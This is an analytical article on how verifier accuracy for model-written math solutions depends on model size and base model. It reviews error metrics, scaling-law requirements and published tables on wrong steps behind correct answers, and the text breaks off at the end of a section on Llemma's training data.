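# Do larger models and better base models judge mathematical reasoning more accurately?

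## Verifiers, error rates and what a scaling law would claim

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first pretrain it on a large body of text, which yields a base model, and then usually post-train it to follow instructions or to reason at length. Given a mathematical problem, the model writes a solution in steps, ending with an answer. Since about 2021, researchers have also used language models to check model-written solutions. The model that writes the solution is called the solver, and the model that judges it is called the verifier. One model can do both.

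A developer can draw many solutions from a solver and keep the one a verifier rates highest, or train a solver by rewarding work that a verifier passes. How well either method works depends on how often the verifier errs. Language models generally become more capable with scale, which can mean the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or the amount of computation spent on pretraining, so we might expect larger verifiers to err less. Testing that expectation is easier than determining whether verifiers improve regularly enough to predict the error rate of one not yet built. The quality of the base model complicates both questions.

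### Right answers on wrong steps

The cheapest check compares the final answer with an answer key. A problem that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used to illustrate step labelling shows what this can miss. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator; the task is to find the numerator, which is 14. Here is a faulty solution, invented for illustration:

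1. Let the numerator be x. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
2. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and 5x = 2(3x − 7).
3. Expanding the bracket gives 5x = 6x + 14.
4. Subtracting 5x from both sides gives 0 = x + 14, so x = 14.

Step 3 has the wrong sign, since 2 × (−7) is −14. Step 4 has another sign error, since 0 = x + 14 means x = −14. The two errors cancel, so the solution passes a check against the answer key.

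Errors that cancel out are only one way unsound reasoning can reach a right answer. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had people read solutions with correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter solver and sorted the unsound ones into six kinds. The most common, with 34 cases, was performing an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. In 22 cases a bad method happened to give the right number, as when cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4. In other cases the solver computed x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asked only for |x|, or it wrote down the correct result after some confused working without deriving it.

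Stronger solvers also reach right answers through wrong steps. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined solutions to hard physics questions by three frontier models of 2026 and found an error in 24 of the 154 that reached the right answer, a wrong-step share of about 16%. In mathematics the share rises with difficulty, from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest competition set in *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

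Such shares depend on what the annotators count as wrong. Mang and colleagues include slips that don't change the answer, whereas *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) allows annotators to overlook minor ones. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first "major" mistake, meaning incorrect information or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach a correct solution. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore come from different instructions to annotators.

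### Kinds of verifier

A process reward model is a language model trained further to score each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral (ambiguous, for instance technically valid but misleading), then trained a model to predict each step's correctness from the text up to the end of that step. They released the labels, which Xia, Li and colleagues used in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) to train ReasonEval, a family of step scorers built on several base models.

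Step scores still have to be combined into a verdict on the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step probabilities, while Xia and colleagues take the lowest one. The choice matters for long solutions. If twenty steps each score 0.95, the product is 0.36 but the minimum is 0.95. The verdict also requires a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, counts the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error and passes a solution with no such step.

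The outcome reward model is similar, but it learns from labels that record only whether the final answer was right. The two types can overlap in what they learn. On grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues found that the predictions of models trained on outcome labels agreed better with human step labels than with the outcome labels themselves.

A prompted verifier needs no special training. The researcher gives an ordinary language model a problem and a proposed solution and asks it to check the solution. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) told each verifier to reason in writing and then answer "correct" or "incorrect". In other experiments, researchers ask for the number of the first wrong step.

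Proofs require a third kind of judgment because they often have no final answer to compare with a key. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) prompted models to pass or fail entire proofs of Olympiad-level problems. Where human experts had graded the proofs from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct. The team also ran the analysis with a 6, which meant a nearly complete proof, counted as a pass.

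"Flawed" means different things in different experiments. Lu and colleagues call a solution flawed if its final answer is wrong. Xia and colleagues built a test set in which every solution has the right final answer, so a flawed solution there can only be one with a wrong step. A verifier that ignored the steps, solved the problem itself and compared answers could score perfectly on Lu and colleagues' test, but it would pass every flawed solution in Xia and colleagues' test set.

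### Counting a verifier's errors

Suppose a solver writes 100 solutions, 75 sound and 25 flawed, and a verifier judges them all.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Flawed solutions | 7 | 18 | 25 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed solutions that the verifier passes, here 7 of 25, or 28%. The false rejection rate is the share of sound solutions that it fails, here 12 of 75, or 16%. Accuracy is 81%, but a verifier that accepted every solution would still score 75%. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the share of sound solutions accepted (84%) and the share of flawed solutions rejected (72%), which gives 78%. Accepting everything would score 50%, the same as guessing. Balanced accuracy does not show how the errors divide between the two types, since a verifier that accepted 96% of sound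 solutions and rejected only 60% of flawed ones would also score 78%.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the verifier scores a random sound solution above a random flawed one, with ties counted as half. The table contains 75 × 25 = 1,875 such pairs. The verifier accepts the sound solution and rejects the flawed one in 63 × 18 = 1,134 of them, and gives both the same verdict in 657. AUC is therefore 1,462.5 out of 1,875, or 78%. For yes-or-no verdicts, AUC always equals balanced accuracy. The two measures can differ when the verifier gives graded scores, as step scorers do. AUC then covers all possible thresholds, so a verifier can have a high AUC and still pass many flawed solutions at the threshold its users choose.

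ProcessBench uses a stricter score, F1, which is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on correct solutions and the accuracy on flawed ones. On a flawed solution, the verifier must also identify the first wrong step. If it did so for 12 of its 18 rejections above, its accuracy on flawed solutions would be 48% and its F1 about 61%. The same verdicts have a balanced accuracy of 78%, so the two scores can't be compared directly.

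Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the accuracy of the solver alone. This is the practical measure for anyone who wants better answers from a solver. In the table, 63 of the 70 accepted solutions are correct, or 90%, and the solver alone is right 75% of the time, so the gain is 15 points. Gain also depends on the solver. With the same two error rates and a solver that is right 95% of the time, it falls to about 3 points.

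### Three meanings of "false positive rate"

Most papers on verification treat acceptance as the positive verdict, so a false positive is a flawed solution that the verifier accepts. Lu and colleagues use the term this way. *Variation in Verification* (2025) does too, but it reports true positive and true negative rates instead of error rates.

Naik and colleagues reverse the usual meanings of false positive and false negative. Their verifiers look for errors, so a false positive is a correct proof that the verifier rejects, and a false negative is a flawed proof that it accepts. They find that small models are too lenient on proofs, but a reader using the usual definitions would conclude that small models are too harsh. Yeadon and colleagues also treat a flagged error as the positive case.

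Xia and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the wrong-step share. This rate describes the solver, although measuring it takes a verifier or a human reader. The name makes sense if the answer key is treated as the verifier, since the key wrongly accepts solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. But Xia and colleagues divide by all solutions with the right answer, which are the ones the key accepts, while a false acceptance rate divides by all flawed solutions. In the table above, the corresponding fractions would be 7 of 70 and 7 of 25.

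| Work | Term in the paper | Plain equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | false positive rate; false negative rate | false acceptance rate; false rejection rate |
| *Variation in Verification* | true negative rate; true positive rate | 100% minus false acceptance rate; 100% minus false rejection rate |
| Naik and colleagues | false negative rate; false positive rate | false acceptance rate; false rejection rate |
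| Yeadon and colleagues | sensitivity; specificity | 100% minus false acceptance rate; 100% minus false rejection rate |
| Xia and colleagues | false positive rate | wrong-step share |
| Mang and colleagues | false positive rate | wrong-step share |
| Uesato and colleagues | trace error rate | wrong-step share |
| Zheng and colleagues | process error ratio | wrong-step share |

### What a scaling law has to show

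The term "scaling law" comes from work on pretraining. Researchers there measure loss, a number that expresses how badly a model predicts the next token of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model and the third the penalty for finite training. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With an exponent of 0.34, doubling the number of parameters removes about a fifth of the second term and leaves the rest alone.

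The formula makes testable predictions. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and the smaller model did perform better on a wide range of tasks.

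A scaling law for verification would put an error rate, such as the false acceptance rate, in place of L. Four things would have to be in place:

1. verifiers of several sizes from one model family;
2. the same training data at every size, including any step labels used to train the verifier;
3. a fitted formula that links size to the error rate;
4. a correct prediction for a size left out of the fit.

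*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) defines a family as models that differ only in size and number of training tokens, and it fits scaling laws only to families with at least three members. Three is a bare minimum. With the training data fixed, the term B/D^b is constant and merges with E, which leaves three constants to estimate. Three sizes are generally enough to determine those constants even if the formula is wrong, so testing the formula takes at least four. Many published comparisons of verifiers have only two.

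The fourth condition matters most, because a good fit is easy to get. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the Hoffmann formula to the original data and found that it described all the runs well. When they fitted it only to runs that used less computation and used it to predict the loss of those that used more, up to 50 times the computation of the largest run in the fit, the predictions deteriorated. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, explain how this can happen. On synthetic data they found two curves, both within 1% of the best possible fit, whose estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss far outside the fitted range differed by a factor of about 75. The original constants are also in dispute, since a replication, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), arrived at significantly different values for E and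 b.

There is no fixed standard for how far ahead a scaling law should predict, or how accurately. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that its small-model laws held over about one order of magnitude, beyond which sampling error made the forecasts unreliable. Choshen and colleagues estimate that the lowest prediction error one can usually expect is about 4%, roughly the amount by which loss varies when developers train the same model twice from different random starting points. These figures concern loss, which researchers measure over enormous amounts of text. An error rate estimated from a few hundred human-labelled solutions is much noisier, so a law for verification would need either large test sets or a strong effect.

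A finding that larger models make fewer errors can be true and useful, but it falls short of this standard and does not justify a forecast. Xia and colleagues meant a finding of that kind when they wrote that "the scaling law still applies to this field."

### Size, active size and the base model

The size of a mixture-of-experts model can be counted in two ways. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, but a mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its total parameters are all those it stores, and its active parameters are those it uses on a given token. Suppose one such model stores 20 billion parameters and uses 4 billion per token, while another stores 120 billion and uses 5 billion. The second is six times as large by total parameters but only a quarter larger by active parameters, and a reader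 can't tell from a single figure in a model's name which count is being compared. Computation per token depends on the active count, while the capacity to store knowledge depends more on the total. Nobody has settled which count a formula for verification should use.

Parameter count is also a poor guide to how much training a model has had. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports one or two training tokens per parameter for GPT-3 and Gopher and 20 for Chinchilla, and says developers now deliberately train small models far beyond that ratio because small models are cheap to run. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D for N parameters and D training tokens, so pretraining a model with 7 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens takes as much computation as pretraining one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion. If the two were equally good verifiers, a plot of accuracy against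 parameters would show no effect of scale, while a plot against computation would put both models at the same point.

Families also differ in architecture and in the content of their training data. Choshen and colleagues fitted the same formula to many families and found that all five constants often differed dramatically between them. Borrowing the size constants from another family sometimes worked well, but in the OPT family, a forecast for the 175-billion-parameter model from the 13-billion-parameter one was off by 25%. Post-training adds a further difference, large enough that Lu and colleagues treat the base and post-trained versions of a model as members of separate families.

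When a verifier with 70 billion parameters from one developer beats one with 7 billion from another, size is only one possible explanation. To isolate size, an experimenter has to compare models from one family, with the same post-training, on the same set of solutions. Having each model check its own work breaks the last requirement, because the solver then changes along with the verifier, and according to *Variation in Verification* the errors of stronger solvers are harder to detect. To isolate the base model, the experimenter has to change only the pretrained model, keeping the parameter count and the verifier's own training fixed. Comparing a small open model with a frontier model isolates neither, since the two differ in size, pretraining and post-training, and developers seldom publish the size of frontier models.

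## Wrong steps behind correct answers in small and large models

Xia and colleagues compared ten models that write mathematical solutions and found that the larger ones had a lower wrong-step share, so a smaller proportion of their right answers rested on a wrong step. Their statement that the scaling law still applies is about these solvers. A single verifier judged all ten, so the comparison can't show how verifiers improve with size. It is still relevant to verification because the wrong-step share limits how much checking the steps could add to an answer key.

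### Ten solvers and one verifier

The problems were high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset, and each solver wrote 100 solutions to each one. Xia and colleagues kept the solutions with the right final answer and scored their steps with the largest ReasonEval model, which has 34 billion parameters and was trained on human labels for individual steps. They counted a solution as flawed if any step scored below 0.25 for validity, the model's estimated probability that the step is correct.

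Eight of the solvers start from Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Xia and colleagues made two of these, both called LLaMA2-PRM800K, by fine-tuning Llama 2 on about 6,000 solutions with right answers. The other six belong to two existing families, Abel and WizardMath. Abel, which comes from the same research lab as ReasonEval, was trained only on worked solutions, while WizardMath was also trained with reinforcement learning. Each family also has a newer 7-billion-parameter version that starts from Mistral 7B instead.

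| Solver | Base model | Parameters | Right answers | Wrong-step share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-PRM800K | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 7.4% | 40.6% |
| LLaMA2-PRM800K | Llama 2 | 70 billion | 14.7% | 21.8% |
| Abel 001 | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 12.4% | 31.8% |
| Abel | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 15.2% | 29.8% |
| Abel | Llama 2 | 70 billion | 25.7% | 20.0% |
| Abel 002 | Mistral | 7 billion | 30.0% | 22.8% |
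| WizardMath V1.0 | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 8.9% | 34.4% |
| WizardMath | Llama 2 | 13 billion | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| WizardMath | Llama 2 | 70 billion | 18.7% | 16.5% |
| WizardMath V1.1 | Mistral | 7 billion | 31.0% | 16.7% |

The share of correct answers reached through wrong steps fell with model size in all three Llama 2 families. It dropped by 18.8 percentage points for LLaMA2-PRM800K, 14.8 for WizardMath and 9.8 for Abel from 13 to 70 billion parameters. The drop from 7 to 13 billion was only two or three points. LLaMA2-PRM800K gives the cleanest comparison because Xia and colleagues trained both sizes on the same solutions.

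Human readers found wrong steps behind 29.2% of the correct answers from Abel's 13-billion-parameter model and 28.3% of those from WizardMath's, close to the verifier's 29.8% and 31.3%. This agreement is weaker support for the verifier than it looks, partly because Xia and colleagues used the human figures to help set its threshold at 0.25. The score distributions of different solvers had only suggested a value somewhere between 0.15 and 0.35. The readers also saw just one solution per problem, and these solvers are right about 15% and 11% of the time. On a test set of 500 problems, that would leave about 76 and 55 correct answers, with a standard error of five or six points. Nobody checked the 7- or 70-billion-parameter solvers by hand.

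### Three points on a curve

The simplest scaling law would be a power law, S = A/N^a, where S is the wrong-step share and N the number of parameters. On a plot of log S against log N, it is a straight line that falls with slope a. Any two sizes give an estimate of the slope:

a = log(S₁/S₂) / log(N₂/N₁)

For Abel, the slope is log(31.8/29.8) / log(13/7), or about 0.10, from 7 to 13 billion parameters, and about 0.24 from 13 to 70 billion. For WizardMath, the slopes are about 0.15 and 0.38. The slope more than doubles in both families, whereas a power law has a constant slope.

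A power law fitted to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models predicts a share of 25.0% for Abel and 24.2% for WizardMath at 70 billion parameters. The measured shares were 20.0% and 16.5%, so both 70-billion-parameter models did better than predicted. Adding a positive constant for irreducible error, as in the Hoffmann formula, makes the fit worse, because it flattens the curve as the parameter count grows, while these curves steepen. Only a negative constant would fit, and it would eventually predict a share below zero.

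None of this refutes a power law, because 7 and 13 billion are so close together that a small error in either reading changes the first slope a great deal. If we replace the verifier's figure for WizardMath 13B with the human one, 28.3%, both slopes come out at about 0.32 and the three points fall almost on a straight line. A reading of 28.1% instead of 29.8% would do the same for Abel. An error of two or three points in the middle reading is enough to decide whether the data look like a power law. The table supports a decline with size in three families, but no particular formula for it.

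### Other differences between the solvers

At 7 billion parameters, the share of correct answers with wrong steps behind them was lower for solvers built on Mistral than for those built on Llama 2. It fell from 31.8% to 22.8% for Abel and from 34.4% to 16.7% for WizardMath. Xia and colleagues credit the base model. However, the Mistral solvers are also new releases of Abel and WizardMath, and Xia and colleagues offer no evidence that the developers kept the fine-tuning data and method unchanged. WizardMath's drop was about twice as large as Abel's, so fine-tuning affects at least how much a solver gains from the better base. Mistral probably accounts for some of the improvement, but the table doesn't show how much.

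A subtler problem with size comparisons is that larger solvers get different problems right. In an invented example, a small solver has a wrong-step share of 10% on easy problems and 50% on hard ones, and 90 of its 100 right answers are to easy problems, so its overall share is 14%. A larger solver is more reliable on both kinds, with shares of 5% and 30%, but its overall share is higher, at 15%, because 40 of its 100 right answers are to hard problems.

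This effect makes larger solvers look worse, so the benefit of size on a given problem may be greater than the table suggests. Comparing shares only on problems that both solvers get right would measure that benefit. A cruder method is to compare solvers with similar accuracy. LLaMA2-PRM800K 70B and Abel 13B have accuracies of 14.7% and 15.2%, and the larger model has the lower share (21.8% against 29.8%), although the two also differ in their fine-tuning.

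### How a verifier's errors distort the share

Suppose a verifier has a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 8%, so it flags 80% of flawed solutions and 8% of sound ones. If 20% of a solver's right answers are truly flawed, the verifier correctly flags 16% of the total and wrongly flags another 6.4% (8% of the remaining 80%). The measured share is 22.4%. In general,

measured share = 8% + 0.72 × true share

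where 0.72 is the difference between the two flagging rates. A flawless solver would still show a share of 8%, and a true difference of 10 points between two solvers would shrink to 7.2.

Even constant error rates therefore change the exponent of a scaling law. If ReasonEval had the error rates in this example, WizardMath's true shares would be 32.4% at 13 billion parameters and 11.8% at 70 billion, and the slope between them would be 0.60 instead of 0.38. Error rates that vary with the solver can even create a trend where none exists. *Variation in Verification* found that the errors of stronger solvers are harder to detect. If 30% of right answers are flawed for both a small and a large solver, but the verifier catches 80% of the small solver's flaws and only 60% of the large one's, the measured shares are 29.6% and 23.6%. This effect could explain some of the decline in ReasonEval's table,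 and a human check at 13 billion parameters can't rule it out.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, built a detector for right answers that a solver reaches by an illegitimate shortcut, and tested it on 300 solutions labelled by specialists with doctorates. The specialists marked 35.2% as shortcuts and the detector 32.4%. These totals are close because the detector caught only 61% of the specialists' cases but also, as the reported figures imply, flagged about 17% of the legitimate solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their measured shares as lower bounds, but with these error rates that would hold only for solvers that take shortcuts in more than about 30% of their right answers. Below that, false alarms would outnumber misses. The error rates also vary between solvers. The detector flagged just 11.0% of the right answers from one model, Kimi-K3, so it must have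 flagged less than 17% of that model's legitimate solutions.

The choice of verifier and cut-off can affect the measured share of flawed solutions more than any property of the solver. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) applied an automatic reasoning score to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and counted anything under 0.8 as flawed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the flawed share was 44.3% for Mistral-7B, 59.2% for Llama-3-8B and 62.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Experts who read solutions for ProcessBench found flaws in 7 of 200 that reached the right answer to GSM8K problems. The solvers there included Llama-3-8B, with 13 fully sound solutions, and Qwen2.5-7B, with 15. Even if all 7 flawed solutions had come from one of these two models, its flawed share would have been 35% for Llama-3-8B or 32% for Qwen2.5-7B.

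### The floor near 20%

Xia and colleagues also observed that as accuracy rises, the wrong-step share falls to about 20% and stays there, which they interpreted as a bottleneck in reasoning quality. The evidence comes from the four most accurate solvers, which are right on 18.7% to 31.0% of attempts and have shares between 16.5% and 22.8%. WizardMath V1.1, with 7 billion parameters, has almost the same share as WizardMath 70B, although it is right far more often. Of every 100 attempts, the smaller model produces about 26 solutions with a right answer and no flagged step, compared with about 16 for the larger one.

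Such a floor could be real, but both of the distortions above would also produce one. False rejections keep every measured share above some minimum, and a more accurate solver takes on harder problems, where its share is higher. The floor is also hard to reconcile with the scaling claim, which rests on the same table. The decline gets steeper with size within the Llama 2 families, and it seems to stop only when we add the Mistral solvers to the comparison.

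Later human labels for MATH give a similar figure. In the ProcessBench data, which Zheng and colleagues collected from twelve newer solvers, 18.8% of the MATH solutions that reached the right answer contained a wrong step. But the share was 3.5% on GSM8K, so if there is a floor, it depends on the problems and is not always near 20%.

### Harder problems

ProcessBench has the largest set of human labels on this question. The annotators had or were working towards doctorates in mathematics, and they were given reference solutions. Three of them had to agree on the location of the first error, and Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which the annotators could not agree.

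| Problem set | Level | Right answers examined | With a wrong step | Wrong-step share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | High-school competition | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

The share of correct answers with wrong steps behind them grows fifteenfold from the easiest set to the hardest. In ReasonEval's table, a tenfold increase in parameters at most halves this share. Zheng and colleagues left the less accurate solvers out of the two Olympiad sets, so weak solvers don't explain the rise.

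Some notation from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, helps to explain why difficulty has such a large effect. Let p be the probability that a solver's reasoning is sound, α the probability that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the probability that unsound reasoning does. It follows that

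wrong-step share = (1 − p)β / (pα + (1 − p)β)

With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the share of correct answers that come from unsound reasoning is about 3% if the solver reasons soundly 80% of the time. The share rises to 10% if the solver reasons soundly 50% of the time, and to 50% if it does so only 10% of the time. It rises on harder problems in this example because sound reasoning becomes rarer, while unsound reasoning remains just as likely to reach the correct answer. The same formula suggests why size should help on a fixed set of problems, since a better solver has a higher p, and why the benefit may not be visible when the problems get harder as the solvers improve.

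Frontier models also use shortcuts more often on harder problems. Ren and colleagues found that the share of shortcut solutions rose from 2.2% on common mathematical problems to 28.3% on Olympiad-level problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions. Depending on the frontier model, 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers came from shortcuts.

A shortcut may contain no wrong step, so these numbers don't measure the share of solutions with wrong steps. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The solver took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until one product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory. But the matching product proves the answer, because a number has only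 one prime factorization.

### Size in newer solvers

Measurements on newer models give less support for an effect of size. Zheng and colleagues plotted the wrong-step share for each solver in ProcessBench and found that none stood out, although the solvers ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. This is weak evidence against a size effect, because the numbers per solver are small. Each of the eight solvers contributed about 60 right answers to each Olympiad set, and a share of 32% measured on 60 solutions has a standard error of about six points. A 10-point difference between two solvers, like the one between the Abel models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, could easily go unnoticed.

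A smaller model can make fewer wrong steps behind its correct answers than a larger model from another family. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* reports human checks of solutions to problems from AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters had wrong steps behind them less often than those from Llama-3.1 with 70 billion. Qwen's specialized training in mathematics, which Llama lacked, outweighed a 47-fold difference in size. Llama more often skipped steps or made logical errors. One of its solutions listed three steps, which were to derive a formula, simplify it and calculate a ratio, but carried out none of them before giving the right answer. The solutions were a select group, since a reward model had picked the best of 256 attempts at each problem.

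Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, tested directly for an effect of model size by giving 29 models 200 new Olympiad-level problems. Each problem asks for the best constant in an inequality or the correct relation between two expressions. Four prompted verifiers each checked the steps for one kind of flaw: generalizing from examples, logical gaps, unjustified approximations or faulty arithmetic. Larger models gave more right answers, but hardly any more of their solutions were both right and passed all four checks. Six of Qwen2.5 7B's 70 right answers passed, compared with five of Qwen2.5 72B's 84, so 91% and 94% of their right answers came with steps that failed at least one check.

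This counts against the idea that size alone produces rigorous solutions, but it doesn't show how the share depends on size. When almost every solution fails, a moderate improvement in reasoning barely changes the share, and the comparison rests on 6 solutions against 5. The verifiers also made mistakes. On a sample with human labels, three of them agreed with people at least 91% of the time, but the arithmetic checker agreed only 71% of the time. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, did far better than either Qwen model. It gave 42 sound solutions among 74 right answers, so 43% of its right answers came with flawed solutions. This shows that a model can pass the test, but not whether size helps, because OpenAI has not published o3's size.

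Mang and colleagues tested leading models on 32 problems that their own 4-billion-parameter solver had answered correctly at least once, but never by sound reasoning. GPT-5 gave 29 right answers, 4 of them by flawed reasoning. The reasoning was also flawed in 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 right answers, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The lowest share, GPT-5's 14%, is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 31%. Because the problems were selected for their tendency to produce flawed solutions, these shares don't measure how often the models reason badly on ordinary problems. They do show that the strongest models of 2025 still sometimes reached right answers by flawed reasoning.

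### The same size with different training

Training can change how often correct answers rest on wrong steps, even when size and base model stay the same. Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. When a model needed just one right answer across many attempts at a problem, the base model eventually caught up with the trained one. But when the reasoning also had to be sound, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Many of the base model's additional right answers evidently came from unsound reasoning, at least according to the 8-billion-parameter verifier used in the study.

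They explain the gain using the quantities above. As long as α is greater than β, sound reasoning earns the reward more often than unsound reasoning, so training on answers alone raises p. But a lucky or memorized answer also earns the full reward. Mang and colleagues found signs of memorization when they made their 4-billion-parameter solver answer without working. On problems where it had earlier stated the correct result without deriving it, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses 83% of the time, compared with 63% on problems where its reasoning had other kinds of flaws.

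Mang and colleagues then trained the same 4-billion-parameter base model with a different reward, which scored the whole solution against criteria written for each problem. The unexplained jumps fell from 175 to 50, and operations performed without checking that they were allowed fell from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, apparently because the model now wrote out more of its working. An annotator who overlooks these errors would therefore see a larger improvement than one who counts them.

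## One evaluator trained on seven base models

The verifier that scored those ten solvers was the best of seven that Xia and colleagues trained on the same human step labels. Each started from a different base model, so comparing their errors shows how much a trained verifier's accuracy depends on its base model. The comparison is a weaker test of size, because only two of the seven base models are different sizes from the same family.

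### From step labels to a score

The labels come from Lightman and colleagues' PRM800K dataset, which covers about 75,000 GPT-4 solutions to MATH problems. A language model normally ends in a layer that gives a probability for every possible next token. Xia and colleagues replaced this layer with one that gives the probabilities that a step is positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but no progress) or negative (incorrect). The verifier gives these probabilities at the last token of each step, when it has processed the whole step.

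A step's validity is the sum of its positive and neutral probabilities, and its redundancy is the neutral probability alone. If the three probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the step has a validity of 0.9 and a redundancy of 0.3. A solution's validity is the lowest among its steps and its redundancy is the highest, so one bad step is enough to give the whole solution a bad score.

The ranking of base models depends on how neutral steps are scored. When Xia and colleagues counted only the positive probability as validity, the AUC of the verifier built on Mistral-7B fell from 85.1% to 76.5%, putting it behind the verifier built on Llemma-7B, whose AUC fell only from 84.3% to 82.9%.

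### The effect of the base model

Every verifier had the same training data and settings. The test set contains 159 solutions by Abel and WizardMath solvers, all of which reach the right final answer. Undergraduates with a solid mathematical background labelled the solutions and found a wrong step in 83 of them and none in the other 76.

| Starting model | Derived from | AUC, whole solutions | AUC, single steps | AUC, redundancy |
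|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | – | 79.5% | 80.0% | 62.8% |
| WizardMath-7B-V1.0 | Llama 2 | 81.9% | 83.9% | 65.6% |
| Llemma-7B | Llama 2 | 84.3% | 90.5% | 63.0% |
| Mistral-7B | – | 85.1% | 85.7% | 63.4% |
| Abel-7B-002 | Mistral | 86.2% | 90.5% | 63.6% |
| WizardMath-7B-V1.1 | Mistral | 87.5% | 89.5% | 64.8% |
| Llemma-34B | Llama 2 | 90.8% | 92.8% | 62.7% |

On whole solutions, scores vary by 8.0 points across the six verifiers with 7 billion parameters, more than the 6.5-point difference between the two Llemma sizes. On single steps, scores vary by 10.5 points across the same six verifiers, but the two Llemma sizes differ by only 2.3 points.

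Comparing four of the verifiers roughly separates the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. Replacing Llama 2 with Mistral added 5.6 points for both the plain models and the WizardMath versions. WizardMath's fine-tuning added 2.4 points on either base. The exact match is probably partly coincidence, and the two WizardMath versions may differ in more than their base. The Abel and WizardMath verifiers may also have had an advantage, because the test solutions came from their own model families.

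Llemma-7B gives a cleaner comparison because the parameter count and step labels stay the same. In *Llemma*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of Code Llama on scientific papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code. Code Llama is itself Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens of code. At 7 billion parameters, both rounds of training together raised accuracy on MATH from 3.2% for Llama 2 to 18.0% for Llemma. The verifier's AUC rose by 4.8 points.

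Xia and colleagues report a positive correlation between a starting model's accuracy on MATH and the AUC of the verifier built on it, but give no coefficient. Together, the two papers give MATH scores for every starting model except plain Mistral. Among the other five 7-billion-parameter models, AUC rises with MATH accuracy without exception, by about a quarter of a point for each percentage point on MATH.

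Llemma-34B doesn't fit this pattern. It solves 25.0% of MATH problems, fewer than Abel-7B-002 (30.0%) or WizardMath-7B-V1.1 (31.0%), yet it is the best verifier. A line fitted to the five smaller models predicts an AUC of 85.6% for it, about five points below the actual figure. Xia and colleagues credit both scale and continued pretraining on mathematics. But Llemma-7B also had that pretraining and lies within a point of the line, so scale is the more likely explanation.

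### One step in size, with unequal training

Azerbayev and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llemma model on 200 billion tokens of mathematical text and the 34-billion-parameter one on only 50 billion. Their collection held 55 billion tokens, so training went through it about three times for the smaller model and not quite once for the larger one.

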